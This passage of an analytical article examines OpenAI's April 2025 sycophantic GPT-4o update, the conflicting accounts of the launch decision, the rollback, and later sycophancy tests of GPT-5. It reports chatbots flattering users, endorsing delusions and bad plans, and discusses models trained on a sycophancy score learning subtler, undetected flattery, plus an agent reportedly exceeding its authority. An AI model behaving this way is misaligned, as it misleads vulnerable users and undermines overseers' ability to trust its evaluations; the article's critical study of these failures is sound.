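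- **Mimicry.** The user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. The tester had already checked that the model knew the right poet, and now counts the replies that repeat the mistake without mentioning that poet.

The researchers put their code and data online. They also tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 18 months before the April update. OpenAI could have run the same tests on every version it was considering. It had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but their work was not part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests, and that some AI experts were astounded that the company did not yet have any.

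It is less certain that these tests would have caught the April model. Three of the four tests concern facts, whereas the posts from April mostly showed ChatGPT praising plans and endorsing feelings. GPT-4 was also the most robust of the five models when a user suggested a wrong answer. The Model Spec's rule covers both kinds of sycophancy, as Fortune pointed out during the episode, because it applies to subjective and objective questions.

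The feedback test comes closest to what went wrong, but it measures only how much the praise changes with the user's stated opinion. A model that calls every poem a masterpiece, including the ones the user dislikes, would show little or no change and could score well. To catch that model, a tester would also need to include poems known to be bad and check whether the model says they are bad.

More recent research also suggests that relying on a single sycophancy score would be risky. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations that put social pressure on a model. A classifier that saw only the model's answers could identify the kind 57.8% of the time, but the three were perfectly distinguishable in the model's internal activity from the 14th layer onward. Each kind was also strongest on different inputs, so a test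 built around one sort of prompt may reveal little about the others. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy. They found five main approaches and complained that none of this research checks whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic, which is roughly what a vibe check does, though with only a handful of employees.

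A company also has to act on what its tests find. Anthropic had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, but Claude 1.3 still wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when Sharma and colleagues challenged its answers.

### Two accounts of the decision

Before launch, the update had scored well and trial users liked it, but some testers were uneasy. In its second postmortem, OpenAI describes having to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

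Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a fuller account in the New York Times in November 2025. The paper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The article focuses on Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which ran the vibe check on HH.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
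|---|---|---|
| Trial users | They seemed to like the update. | They preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. |
| Staff who tried the model | Some felt it was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style. | Model Behavior said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. |
| Sycophancy before launch | Staff had discussed the risk "for a while", but nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. | Model Behavior set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss it. |
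| Reason for launching | Trial users gave positive signals. | Performance metrics won out over the vibe check. |

The two accounts of the testers' warnings can both be true, but only if OpenAI's is read narrowly. Perhaps the testers wrote "tone" in their formal feedback and "sycophancy" on Slack. "Over-the-top language" is a complaint about tone. The timing could also explain the difference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the Slack channel between their descriptions of the vibe check and the launch, but do not date it, so it may have been part of the longer discussion that OpenAI acknowledges.

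If the Times account is accurate, the team responsible for the model's tone could describe the fault fairly exactly and had a name for it, which makes the decision to launch harder to excuse. Someone who read only the postmortem would probably conclude that the testers were vaguely uneasy and couldn't say what was wrong. The Times's evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Three employees described the Slack channel, and one member of Model Behavior said the team had found HH off, but they were recalling these events several months later, when they already knew how the launch had turned out.

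OpenAI's silence about returning users may matter more. It lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests, but explains the launch by saying that people liked the model. Four employees told the Times that HH also brought users back more often. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by April the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for his team. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches this rate because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable, but it gave the decision-makers a commercial reason to like HH, and OpenAI left that reason out of the postmortem.

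None of this shows that OpenAI knowingly released a sycophantic model to increase usage, though some retellings go beyond the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the Model Behavior team "warned against the release" and management approved it to prioritise engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote only that the team said HH felt off and that the metrics outweighed that concern. They do not report that the team asked for a delay or that anyone put engagement ahead of a known danger. The Journal's sources say some employees had warned earlier that overusing user signals in training could make a model unsafe. Those warnings concerned the training method, which engineers kept using because GPT-4o had been so popular.

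The accounts also differ on the order of the checks. OpenAI lists the vibe checks before the A/B test, while the Times puts the Model Behavior team's check after it. If the Times is right, the testers had to argue against a version that users had already preferred, which is harder. If OpenAI's list reflects the actual order, the company may have tried the update on users after its own experts had expressed doubts.

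### Should the testers have had a veto?

OpenAI's defence is that no set of tests catches everything. It says it tests extensively for the severe risks it knows about, but that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone. On this view, the system worked tolerably well in April, because OpenAI noticed the fault and removed the model within days. Holding back every update that seems slightly off to someone would also delay many good ones.

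The quick reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because this fault was so easy to notice that people were posting ChatGPT's most ridiculous answers for fun. A model that flattered more discreetly could have stayed in use much longer, and even five days is long enough for someone to act on bad advice about medication. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic (see the next section). OpenAI also wasn't looking for the people most at risk. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

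Willison thought OpenAI's biggest miss was overruling the vibe checks because the automated tests and A/B tests looked good. One argument for his view is that OpenAI does vibe checks to catch what the other tests miss, and in those cases the other tests will, by definition, look fine. If good scores always outweigh a bad impression, a vibe check can never stop the kind of fault it is meant to find. Allowing a bad vibe check to block a release would fix this.

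A veto also has drawbacks, and they are hard to estimate. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but it has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. A veto would have blocked good models for little benefit if testers felt uneasy about most updates, but their unease was an excellent warning sign if they felt it only in April. It is also unclear whose taste should prevail, since model designers are a small and unusual group and the users who preferred HH were not simply mistaken about their own experience. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that Altman brought the old model back for paying subscribers.

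OpenAI could also have delayed the launch by a few days to find out what felt off, without giving its testers a permanent veto. A tester could have given HH a dozen terrible business plans and a few messages from people apparently in crisis, then compared its answers with the old model's. If the Times is right about what Model Behavior had noticed, the team already knew what to look for. Nothing in the update was urgent, so the delay would have done OpenAI little harm.

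In the second postmortem, OpenAI accepted much of the case against releasing the update. It committed to blocking launches when "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" indicate problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests look good. This gives testers' impressions more weight but not quite a veto, because OpenAI did not say how serious a concern must be to stop a launch, or who decides.

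## Did the rollback and the promised changes fix the problem?

The rollback removed the most flattering version of GPT-4o, but the version OpenAI restored was probably sycophantic too. OpenAI's postmortems call it only "an earlier version" and "the previous GPT‑4o version", and two other accounts disagree about which one it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a release from late March 2025, which OpenAI called GG internally. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says it was the November 2024 version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but gives no source.

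The evidence favours the view that the rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o rather than the November one. In its release notes, OpenAI listed updates to GPT-4o on 20 November 2024 and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025, and wrote on 29 April that it had "reverted the most recent update". Undoing only the April update leaves the March version. The idea that the rollback restored November's version may come from the way OpenAI names models in its API, the service through which outside developers use them. On 27 March OpenAI was still planning to bring that month's improvements to a dated API model "in the coming weeks", so anyone looking for the last dated version could easily have found November's.

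Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the flattery, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG, the version OpenAI rolled back to, among them. Some users had noticed a change at the time. One complained in late March that ChatGPT used to answer "neutrally and cold" but now "just talks like a youth pastor", according to CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour*. eWeek wrote that the whole problem seemed to stem from the March update. The Times reporters write that OpenAI kept GG anyway because it was better at maths, science and coding, and going back further would have meant losing those gains. OpenAI's postmortems gave no sycophancy score for GG or the version it withdrew, so it is hard to say how much the rollback helped.

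OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, although it later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts have "a more limited impact" than changes in post-training. In the first postmortem, it had also promised to refine its training techniques. But its release notes for the three months between the rollback and GPT-5 contain only one entry on improving GPT-4o, about image generation. If OpenAI retrained GPT-4o to flatter less during that time, it didn't announce it in those notes.

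Meanwhile, people continued to have disturbing conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. They describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer of 2025. They don't sort the cases by model version, and some of the conversations began before the April update, so their count doesn't show how many involved GG. Still, the period of risk extended beyond the five days in April.

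Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised this question on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He thought OpenAI should definitely have had sycophancy tests, but wondered what they would have shown, and feared that preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than people assumed. The day before the rollback began, he had told Fortune that it was "concerning" for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones OpenAI wanted. If a developer can write down a rule and still train a model that breaks it, a test can reveal the failure without showing how to fix it.

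### Testing for sycophancy before release

OpenAI promised on 2 May to make sycophancy evaluations part of its deployment process. It did so for GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. The offline test used messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad response. On this test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040.

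OpenAI also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests, which it had not been able to do properly in April. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison used the most recent GPT-4o, which people were using after the rollback, so it is the best evidence that the model still had a problem.

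They leave out the actual rate, though. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%, and with hundreds of millions of users, that is a very large difference in the number of answers affected.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on a similar measure, grading the model's answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. This is a more direct remedy than a new system prompt, but training on a score can improve the score faster than it improves the behaviour. Suppose that out of 100 answers, the old model flatters the user excessively in 10 and agrees with a mistake in another 10, and that the grader detects only the flattery. If training removes eight of the flattering answers and none of the answers that agree with a mistake, the measured rate of sycophancy falls by 80% while the true rate falls by 40%. OpenAI did not say in that section of the system card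 whether it used the same grader for training and for the final test.

In *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models on his blog, wrote that making the flattery subtler was "a large improvement" in the short term, because GPT-4o's had been so obnoxious. In the longer term, he expected a model trained this way to learn to flatter people without their realising it, which would be more dangerous. He concluded that GPT-5's sycophancy "still isn't great".

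OpenAI then widened its tests to cover the kind of conversation that had been most alarming in April. On 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it updated the default model to recognise distress better. OpenAI claimed in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that this work had cut the responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65 to 80%. It also created test conversations on mental health and emotional reliance, and by GPT-5.1 it had made both sets part of its standard safety review before a launch. The mental health tests cover users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance tests check for answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

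OpenAI partly kept another promise from the second postmortem, to treat deeply personal advice as a bigger part of safety work. It began sending conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, and in October 2025 it extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. A new section also discouraged language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

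But a model could pass tests for mental health and emotional reliance and still be sycophantic, for example by calling a hopeless business plan brilliant.

Later results were less encouraging than the big improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model like the one most people get by default, did slightly worse on the offline mental health test than the October version of GPT-5, though still better than the August version. For GPT-5.5 Instant, in 2026, OpenAI used whole simulated conversations and checked every reply instead of only the last. The model did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant, except on emotional reliance, where it did somewhat worse, but the decline was small enough to be chance. Mowshowitz, reviewing GPT-5.5, saw no improvement on these measures and noted that they measure only whether the model violated OpenAI's policy. They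 can therefore miss poor advice that stays within the policy.

### Could a bad feeling now stop a launch?

OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and users in A/B tests liked the model. This promise is also the hardest to check, because outsiders usually don't find out when OpenAI stops a launch.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 despite a slightly worse score on a mental health test, so such a score does not stop a launch by itself. That is defensible because scores vary by chance and a new model may be better in other ways. A more useful example would be a version that users preferred but OpenAI withheld because its testers disliked it. OpenAI faced that choice with HH and got it wrong. It reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests, but the concern was an agent exceeding its authority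 (a later section discusses this case).

Soon after the postmortems, OpenAI reacted quickly to a smaller problem, though again after release. On 6 June 2025 it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. OpenAI credited its automated monitoring with detecting an increase in answers flagged for their content, whereas in April the public had spotted the problem first. The tests before launch had apparently missed the increase.

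OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to spot checks. Its release notes cannot show whether it did, because they describe what shipped and not the discussions beforehand. One entry suggests that problems with tone still get through. On 3 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to improve tone and conversational flow. Thirteen days later it updated the model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving "You'll never believe…" as an example. According to the Times, OpenAI's Model Behavior team had complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, and teasers have much the same effect. This fault was far milder than the one in April 2025, but an experienced tester should notice it within an afternoon, so either the testers missed it or OpenAI decided it could wait.

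OpenAI said it planned to introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model before launch, but only "in some cases". No such phase appears in its release notes up to August 2026, but a trial with a few volunteers might not be listed there, so it is unclear whether OpenAI kept this promise.

### What OpenAI tells users about updates

OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations is easier to check. Its earlier release notes were sometimes uninformative. In August 2024, it introduced a GPT-4o update with the phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that it did not yet know how to describe in detail how the model's answers had changed.

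OpenAI has kept the first half of this promise fairly well. It announced a change to GPT-4o's instructions for making images on 12 May 2025, and in January 2026 a rewrite of the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The April 2025 notes had also mentioned "subtle changes", so OpenAI has improved more in how often it reports changes than in how precisely it describes them. It has reported at least one change late. In an entry dated 4 February 2026, it disclosed that on 10 January it had shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking, and had cut one setting by mistake. The notes contain no separate entry for 10 January.

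OpenAI kept its promise to explain known limitations for only a short time, at least in its release notes. Two entries in June 2025 have a section on limitations. In one, on ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI warned of occasional drops in audio quality and rare invented sounds resembling advertisements or background music. In the other, it listed features that did not yet work with the o3-pro model. But OpenAI included no such section for any of its updates to the Instant models between February and May 2026, which are the closest successors to the April 2025 update because they mostly change style and tone. It described the improvements, and the only drawback it mentioned was the removal of one feature.

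Independent test results lose much of their value if a model can change drastically under the same name without the testers knowing. In a study of ChatGPT, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested the same API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

### A choice of personalities, and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI kept its promise to offer several personalities. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that OpenAI introduced four alongside GPT-5 and presented them as a way to reduce sycophancy. By early 2026, users could also adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. OpenAI had said in the first postmortem that it was looking for ways to bring democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour, and in September 2025 it revised the Model Spec partly in response to public comments.

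It's much less clear that a choice of personalities makes ChatGPT less sycophantic. The choice helps people who find the default too gushing, but they were the ones who noticed the flattery and complained. Someone who believes ChatGPT's praise has little reason to choose a blunter personality and may well choose a warmer one.

The reaction to GPT-5 showed how strong that preference could be. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and many users were furious. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, they found GPT-4o personable and engaging and GPT-5 "stiff and robotic". Others told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, so the people who most wanted the more sycophantic model could pay to keep it.

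In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to the Times. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

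None of this means that OpenAI went back to training on flattery, since a warm assistant can still tell someone that a plan is bad. But OpenAI had launched HH when usage figures looked good and testers were uneasy, and six months later it was again under pressure to raise usage.

GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. OpenAI confirmed the date on 29 January, which gave them 15 days' notice. When it announced the retirement of o3, another older model, that May, it allowed 90 days. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much* (Schechner, 2026) reports that one user, Brandon Estrella, started crying when he heard about the retirement.

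### How many users showed signs of distress?

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people were having worrying conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that 0.07% of users in its sample showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed "potentially heightened levels of ...". At about 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

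Small error rates can badly distort estimates of anything this rare. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 300 are psychotic or manic. A detector catches 240 of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people. The estimated rate would be 0.074%, very close to OpenAI's figure, but two-thirds of the people flagged would be neither psychotic nor manic. An estimate could just as easily be too low, since many people in trouble may never say anything to ChatGPT that reveals it.

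Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They pointed to studies suggesting that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking and so might be especially vulnerable to constant validation. Both this figure and OpenAI's could be right, because OpenAI counted only people who seemed to be showing symptoms, not everyone who could be susceptible.

The estimates also cannot show whether the changes since April worked. OpenAI took the sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and a fair comparison would need the same measurement from the spring. Even that comparison would include some people who would have been ill whatever model they used.

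### How sycophantic are the newer models?

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside check on GPT-5. It examines how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations with someone whose beliefs are becoming delusional or conspiratorial. Most researchers test models automatically through the API, but this team also used the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied each message across by hand.

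The AI model Kimi K2 played the user. It started each conversation with one of 14 openings, which included vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and homemade physics, and kept talking for 20 turns. The team ran every opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the website and through the API, producing 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two assistants graded each reply for four bad behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four good ones, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

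On the website, bad behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was about three times as common per turn in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's own finding that sycophancy had fallen by 69 to 75%, although the two studies measured different things. But GPT-5 was only slightly better on good behaviours such as challenging a delusion, and Kirgis and colleagues conclude that it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

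GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved somewhat worse on the website. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It could also have made the restored GPT-4o look worse than the product people were using.

The study is small, and the two assistants agreed only moderately when grading individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41). The main results held with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5's. The conversations were extreme by design, so they can't show how often an ordinary user gets flattered.

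Two other outside comparisons from 2025 had similar results. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists and found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and tailoring advice to specific conditions. It was still poor at noticing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

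All three comparisons concern models from 2025. Among newer models, Claude 4.6 Opus was the least affected by a user profile in the Meta experiment described earlier. That doesn't show it was less sycophantic overall, because a model could be just as sycophantic with or without a profile.

Anthropic has published a broader figure for Claude, which Willison quoted in May 2026. It used an automatic classifier to examine conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and kept its praise in proportion. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the figure deserves the same caution as OpenAI's scores. The two companies' figures also can't be compared directly, because Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI counted single answers in its A/B measurement.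 If 1% of a model's answers were sycophantic, independently of one another, about 10% of conversations with ten answers would contain at least one sycophantic answer.

The rate also varied greatly by subject. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Some of the most worrying posts about GPT-4o in April 2025 were about these two subjects.

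## How did users, researchers and the press receive the two postmortems?

None of those results existed in the spring of 2025, so readers could judge the postmortems only by their text. People who commented on both mostly found the first inadequate and the second much better, even though it contained worse news about OpenAI.

### The first postmortem

Willison called the 29 April post "relatively thin". He was more struck that OpenAI had published it on its news site at all, and said several journalists had already contacted him about the story. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the explanation "paper thin" and thought he had learned little from it. Goedecke said OpenAI had admitted its mistake "very corporately". TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* was kinder. Its writer got the sense that OpenAI felt it had "dropped the ball" and was doing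 all it could to make amends.

The critics had a point, because anyone following the story already knew that the model flattered people and that Altman found its personality annoying. Fortune had pointed out the conflict with the Model Spec while the rollback was still under way. OpenAI added a general cause and a list of remedies, but did not explain how the update had got through testing.

Some users wanted something more practical than an explanation. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, a user who signed as Ben asked for a simple change log before each update and the option to defer or decline the update. On 2 May, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, but it didn't commit to announcing them in advance or address whether users could defer or decline them.

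In a harsher post in the same thread, a user called the release "digital snake oil" and complained that there was "no accountability". The user thought OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to flatter people so that they would stay longer and eventually pay, but offered no evidence of that motive. The post had one like and Ben's had three, and another member accused someone in the thread of posting through a bot. The thread shows what some users objected to, but gives little indication of how many agreed.

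People also complained on X, where the artist @nearcyan told OpenAI to "take more responsibility for your influence over millions of real people", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, said that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. He expected later models to flatter more skilfully. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Both were worried about the behaviour itself, so a better postmortem would not have addressed their concerns.

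Hours after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit. According to VentureBeat, she said the flattery was unintentional and that OpenAI had made a mistake by giving too much weight to short-term feedback. She considered system prompts too blunt for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, so OpenAI was relying more on training. She also said OpenAI was building new ways to measure sycophancy, which hinted that it had lacked a test for it, as the company admitted on 2 May.

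Jang acknowledged that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-heavy version, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it cringeworthy. Her best-known line from the session, "We didn't bake in enough nuance", is hard to interpret because VentureBeat reported it in two different contexts. In the first account, it comes just before a remark that earlier efforts to reduce hallucinations had made models hedge too much. In the second, published on 2 May, it concerns how OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings.

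Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, heard much the same account from OpenAI in private. The update had seemed minor to OpenAI, but Mollick wrote in *Personality and Persuasion*, published in One Useful Thing, that people had reacted to the change in "their" AI as if a friend had started acting strangely.

### How the second postmortem compares with an outage report

The second postmortem reminded Willison of "a good outage postmortem", except that the incident was a fault in an AI's personality. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) made the same comparison on the same day and credited OpenAI for its transparency.

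A good postmortem of a software failure gives a timeline, the impact in numbers, the cause, and a list of actions, each with an owner and a deadline. If an online shop stopped taking payments, for example, the postmortem might record that an engineer changed a setting at 14:02, payments began failing at 14:09, a customer complained at 14:31, and the engineer reversed the change at 14:40. It would also state that 6,200 orders failed, that the shop's test system had lacked the setting, and that the payments team had until 15 June to add it.

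Such documents are also, by custom, "blameless". The writers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for the weakness in the system that let a mistake through.

| Element | What OpenAI published on 2 May |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Days for the release, the prompt change and the rollback, but none for the A/B test, the testers' warnings or the decision to launch |
| Impact | Kinds of harm, but no number of affected users or conversations |
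| Cause | Suspected training changes, heavily hedged, and a fuller account of why testing missed the fault |
| Actions | Six changes, with no deadlines or named owners |

The timeline also omits that Altman publicly agreed on Friday that the model "glazes too much". OpenAI wrote that "by Sunday" the model was clearly falling short. An outage postmortem would normally record when someone at the company first acknowledged the fault, so that readers could ask why the first fix came two days later.

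The impact of flattery is harder to measure than that of an outage, because a flattering answer, unlike a failed payment, doesn't leave an error in a log. OpenAI could presumably still have counted the people who used the updated model, but outsiders had only anecdotes. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said that after the update he received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual.

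The promises had no deadlines, which made them harder to enforce. OpenAI came closest to giving a date when it said it was "working to do this quickly", referring to its offline evaluations and A/B tests. Companies often remove owners and deadlines from the version of a postmortem they publish, so OpenAI may have had both internally. But readers could not tell when a promise, such as the opt-in alpha phase, was overdue.

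It is also easier to tell when an outage has ended than when sycophancy has, because an outage's errors stop. OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for the restored model, so readers could not tell whether the problem was fixed.

Willison's comparison of the post to an outage postmortem is fair to its explanation of how OpenAI tests and releases models, but the post's numbers and follow-up fall short of that standard. In one respect, OpenAI was more candid than the comparison requires. Many outages begin with a mistake that nobody noticed, but OpenAI said it had considered a warning and made the wrong decision.

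### How serious was the failure?

Two former OpenAI employees welcomed the second post but criticised the practices it described. Ryan Lowe, who said he had been criticising OpenAI recently, was glad it had shared more but still thought that training on thumbs-up ratings was risky. Steven Adler wrote that he respected OpenAI for saying clearly that it had run no tests for sycophancy, and hoped it would now have a test for every goal in the Model Spec.

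Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI too, and called the new information and the promised changes "far better than nothing". But he was astonished that OpenAI had not previously treated problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and judged the process "close to a five alarm fire". He objected that OpenAI tested only for particular faults it had thought of, so adding a sycophancy test would catch another sycophantic model but might miss a different, unforeseen fault.

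Still, he found the carelessness somewhat encouraging, because basic mistakes are easier to fix than deep ones. He also thought OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix them, since they made its product less useful. That second point now looks optimistic, because employees later told the New York Times that the flattering version had brought users back more often.

John Pressman, who writes about language models, did not think outsiders knew enough to judge how serious the failure was. He wrote that the post was better than nothing but too vague to distinguish a "deployment booboo" from a five-alarm fire. OpenAI might have been careless, or it might have taken every reasonable precaution and failed anyway. Pressman considered the second possibility worse, presumably because a careful company would have no obvious mistake to correct. For the time being, he saw outsiders' lack of information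 as a bigger problem than the model's behaviour.

Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had published enough to judge its decision to release the model, but much less about how the training had gone wrong. That seems right, since a missing test and a disregarded warning are enough to condemn the release process. But the post has no experiment that would settle whether a careful developer could have trained the same fault into its model.

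Lambert, writing on 4 May, was more sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and that nearly all of them looked good this time. He understood why AI researchers, who spend their careers improving measurable scores, trusted the scores over a feeling. He added that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and he found it impressive in some ways that such failures don't happen more often. Mowshowitz argued instead that if testers can't explain why a model feels wrong, the company should find out before releasing it.

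Lambert blamed OpenAI for making its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests. He had also criticised the lax release process before the postmortems appeared. But he thought the company had handled the response "very well", and he predicted people would cite the second post as one of the best summaries of how AI companies decide to release a model.

He also thought that publishing the Model Spec had helped OpenAI, because it showed that the company didn't want sycophantic models. He compared this with Google's Gemini, which had caused a backlash by inaccurately inserting diversity into answers about history. He wrote that Gemini's failure would have been "far more forgivable" if Google had published a similar document committing it to factual accuracy. The Model Spec probably did make it easier to believe that the flattery was an accident. It also gave Adler and Fortune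 a written rule to cite against OpenAI.

### Did the new admission cause a second wave of criticism?

After the rollback and the first postmortem, most headlines were about the chatbot. Engadget called it "an ass-kissing weirdo", SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI would make it "less creepy", and Gerken's BBC headline called it "'dangerously' sycophantic". After 2 May, some outlets focused on the company's judgement. VentureBeat's first headline was about the rollback and OpenAI's explanation, and its second was *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025). Roth's headline in The Verge was *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*.

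Franzen was most struck by the post's account of OpenAI overruling its expert testers, and wondered why the company had them if it would not give their views more weight than the crowd's. He asked Altman this on X but had no reply when he published.

Other headlines were no harsher than before. The Decoder had described the rollback as a response to "complaints about tone", and it titled its next article *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

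At least one outlet made the admission sound worse than it was. Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o's overly obedient behavior* appears to misquote Altman, who wrote "we missed the mark". Ynetnews is the English-language site of an Israeli publisher, so translation into Hebrew and back may explain the wording. The article also says OpenAI promised not to release any future model without consensus from all its safety checks, but the postmortem contains no such promise.

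The second wave of criticism seems to have been much smaller than the first. It came mainly from the technology press and people who follow AI closely, whereas the BBC had covered the original behaviour. This impression is based on the prominent coverage, not a count of articles. The timing may have helped OpenAI, which published the second postmortem on a Friday, after it had already removed the model.

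The admissions in the second post exposed OpenAI to further criticism. By 1 May people already knew that the model endorsed dangerous ideas, that this broke OpenAI's own rules, and that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The second post added that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, had gone ahead despite testers' unease, and had not treated such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Franzen's complaint about the testers depended on that information, as did much of Mowshowitz's attack on the process. Emmett Shear's argument against training on user feedback also became more pointed once OpenAI had confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

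OpenAI's candour gave its critics more to criticise, but Adler, Lowe and Mowshowitz all combined their criticism with thanks, and Willison was "delighted" with the post. All four value disclosure and want more of it, and they may not represent ChatGPT's users, most of whom probably never read either post. Public concern later grew for other reasons. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published in July, responded to an article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them spiralling.

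### Did OpenAI lose users or revenue?

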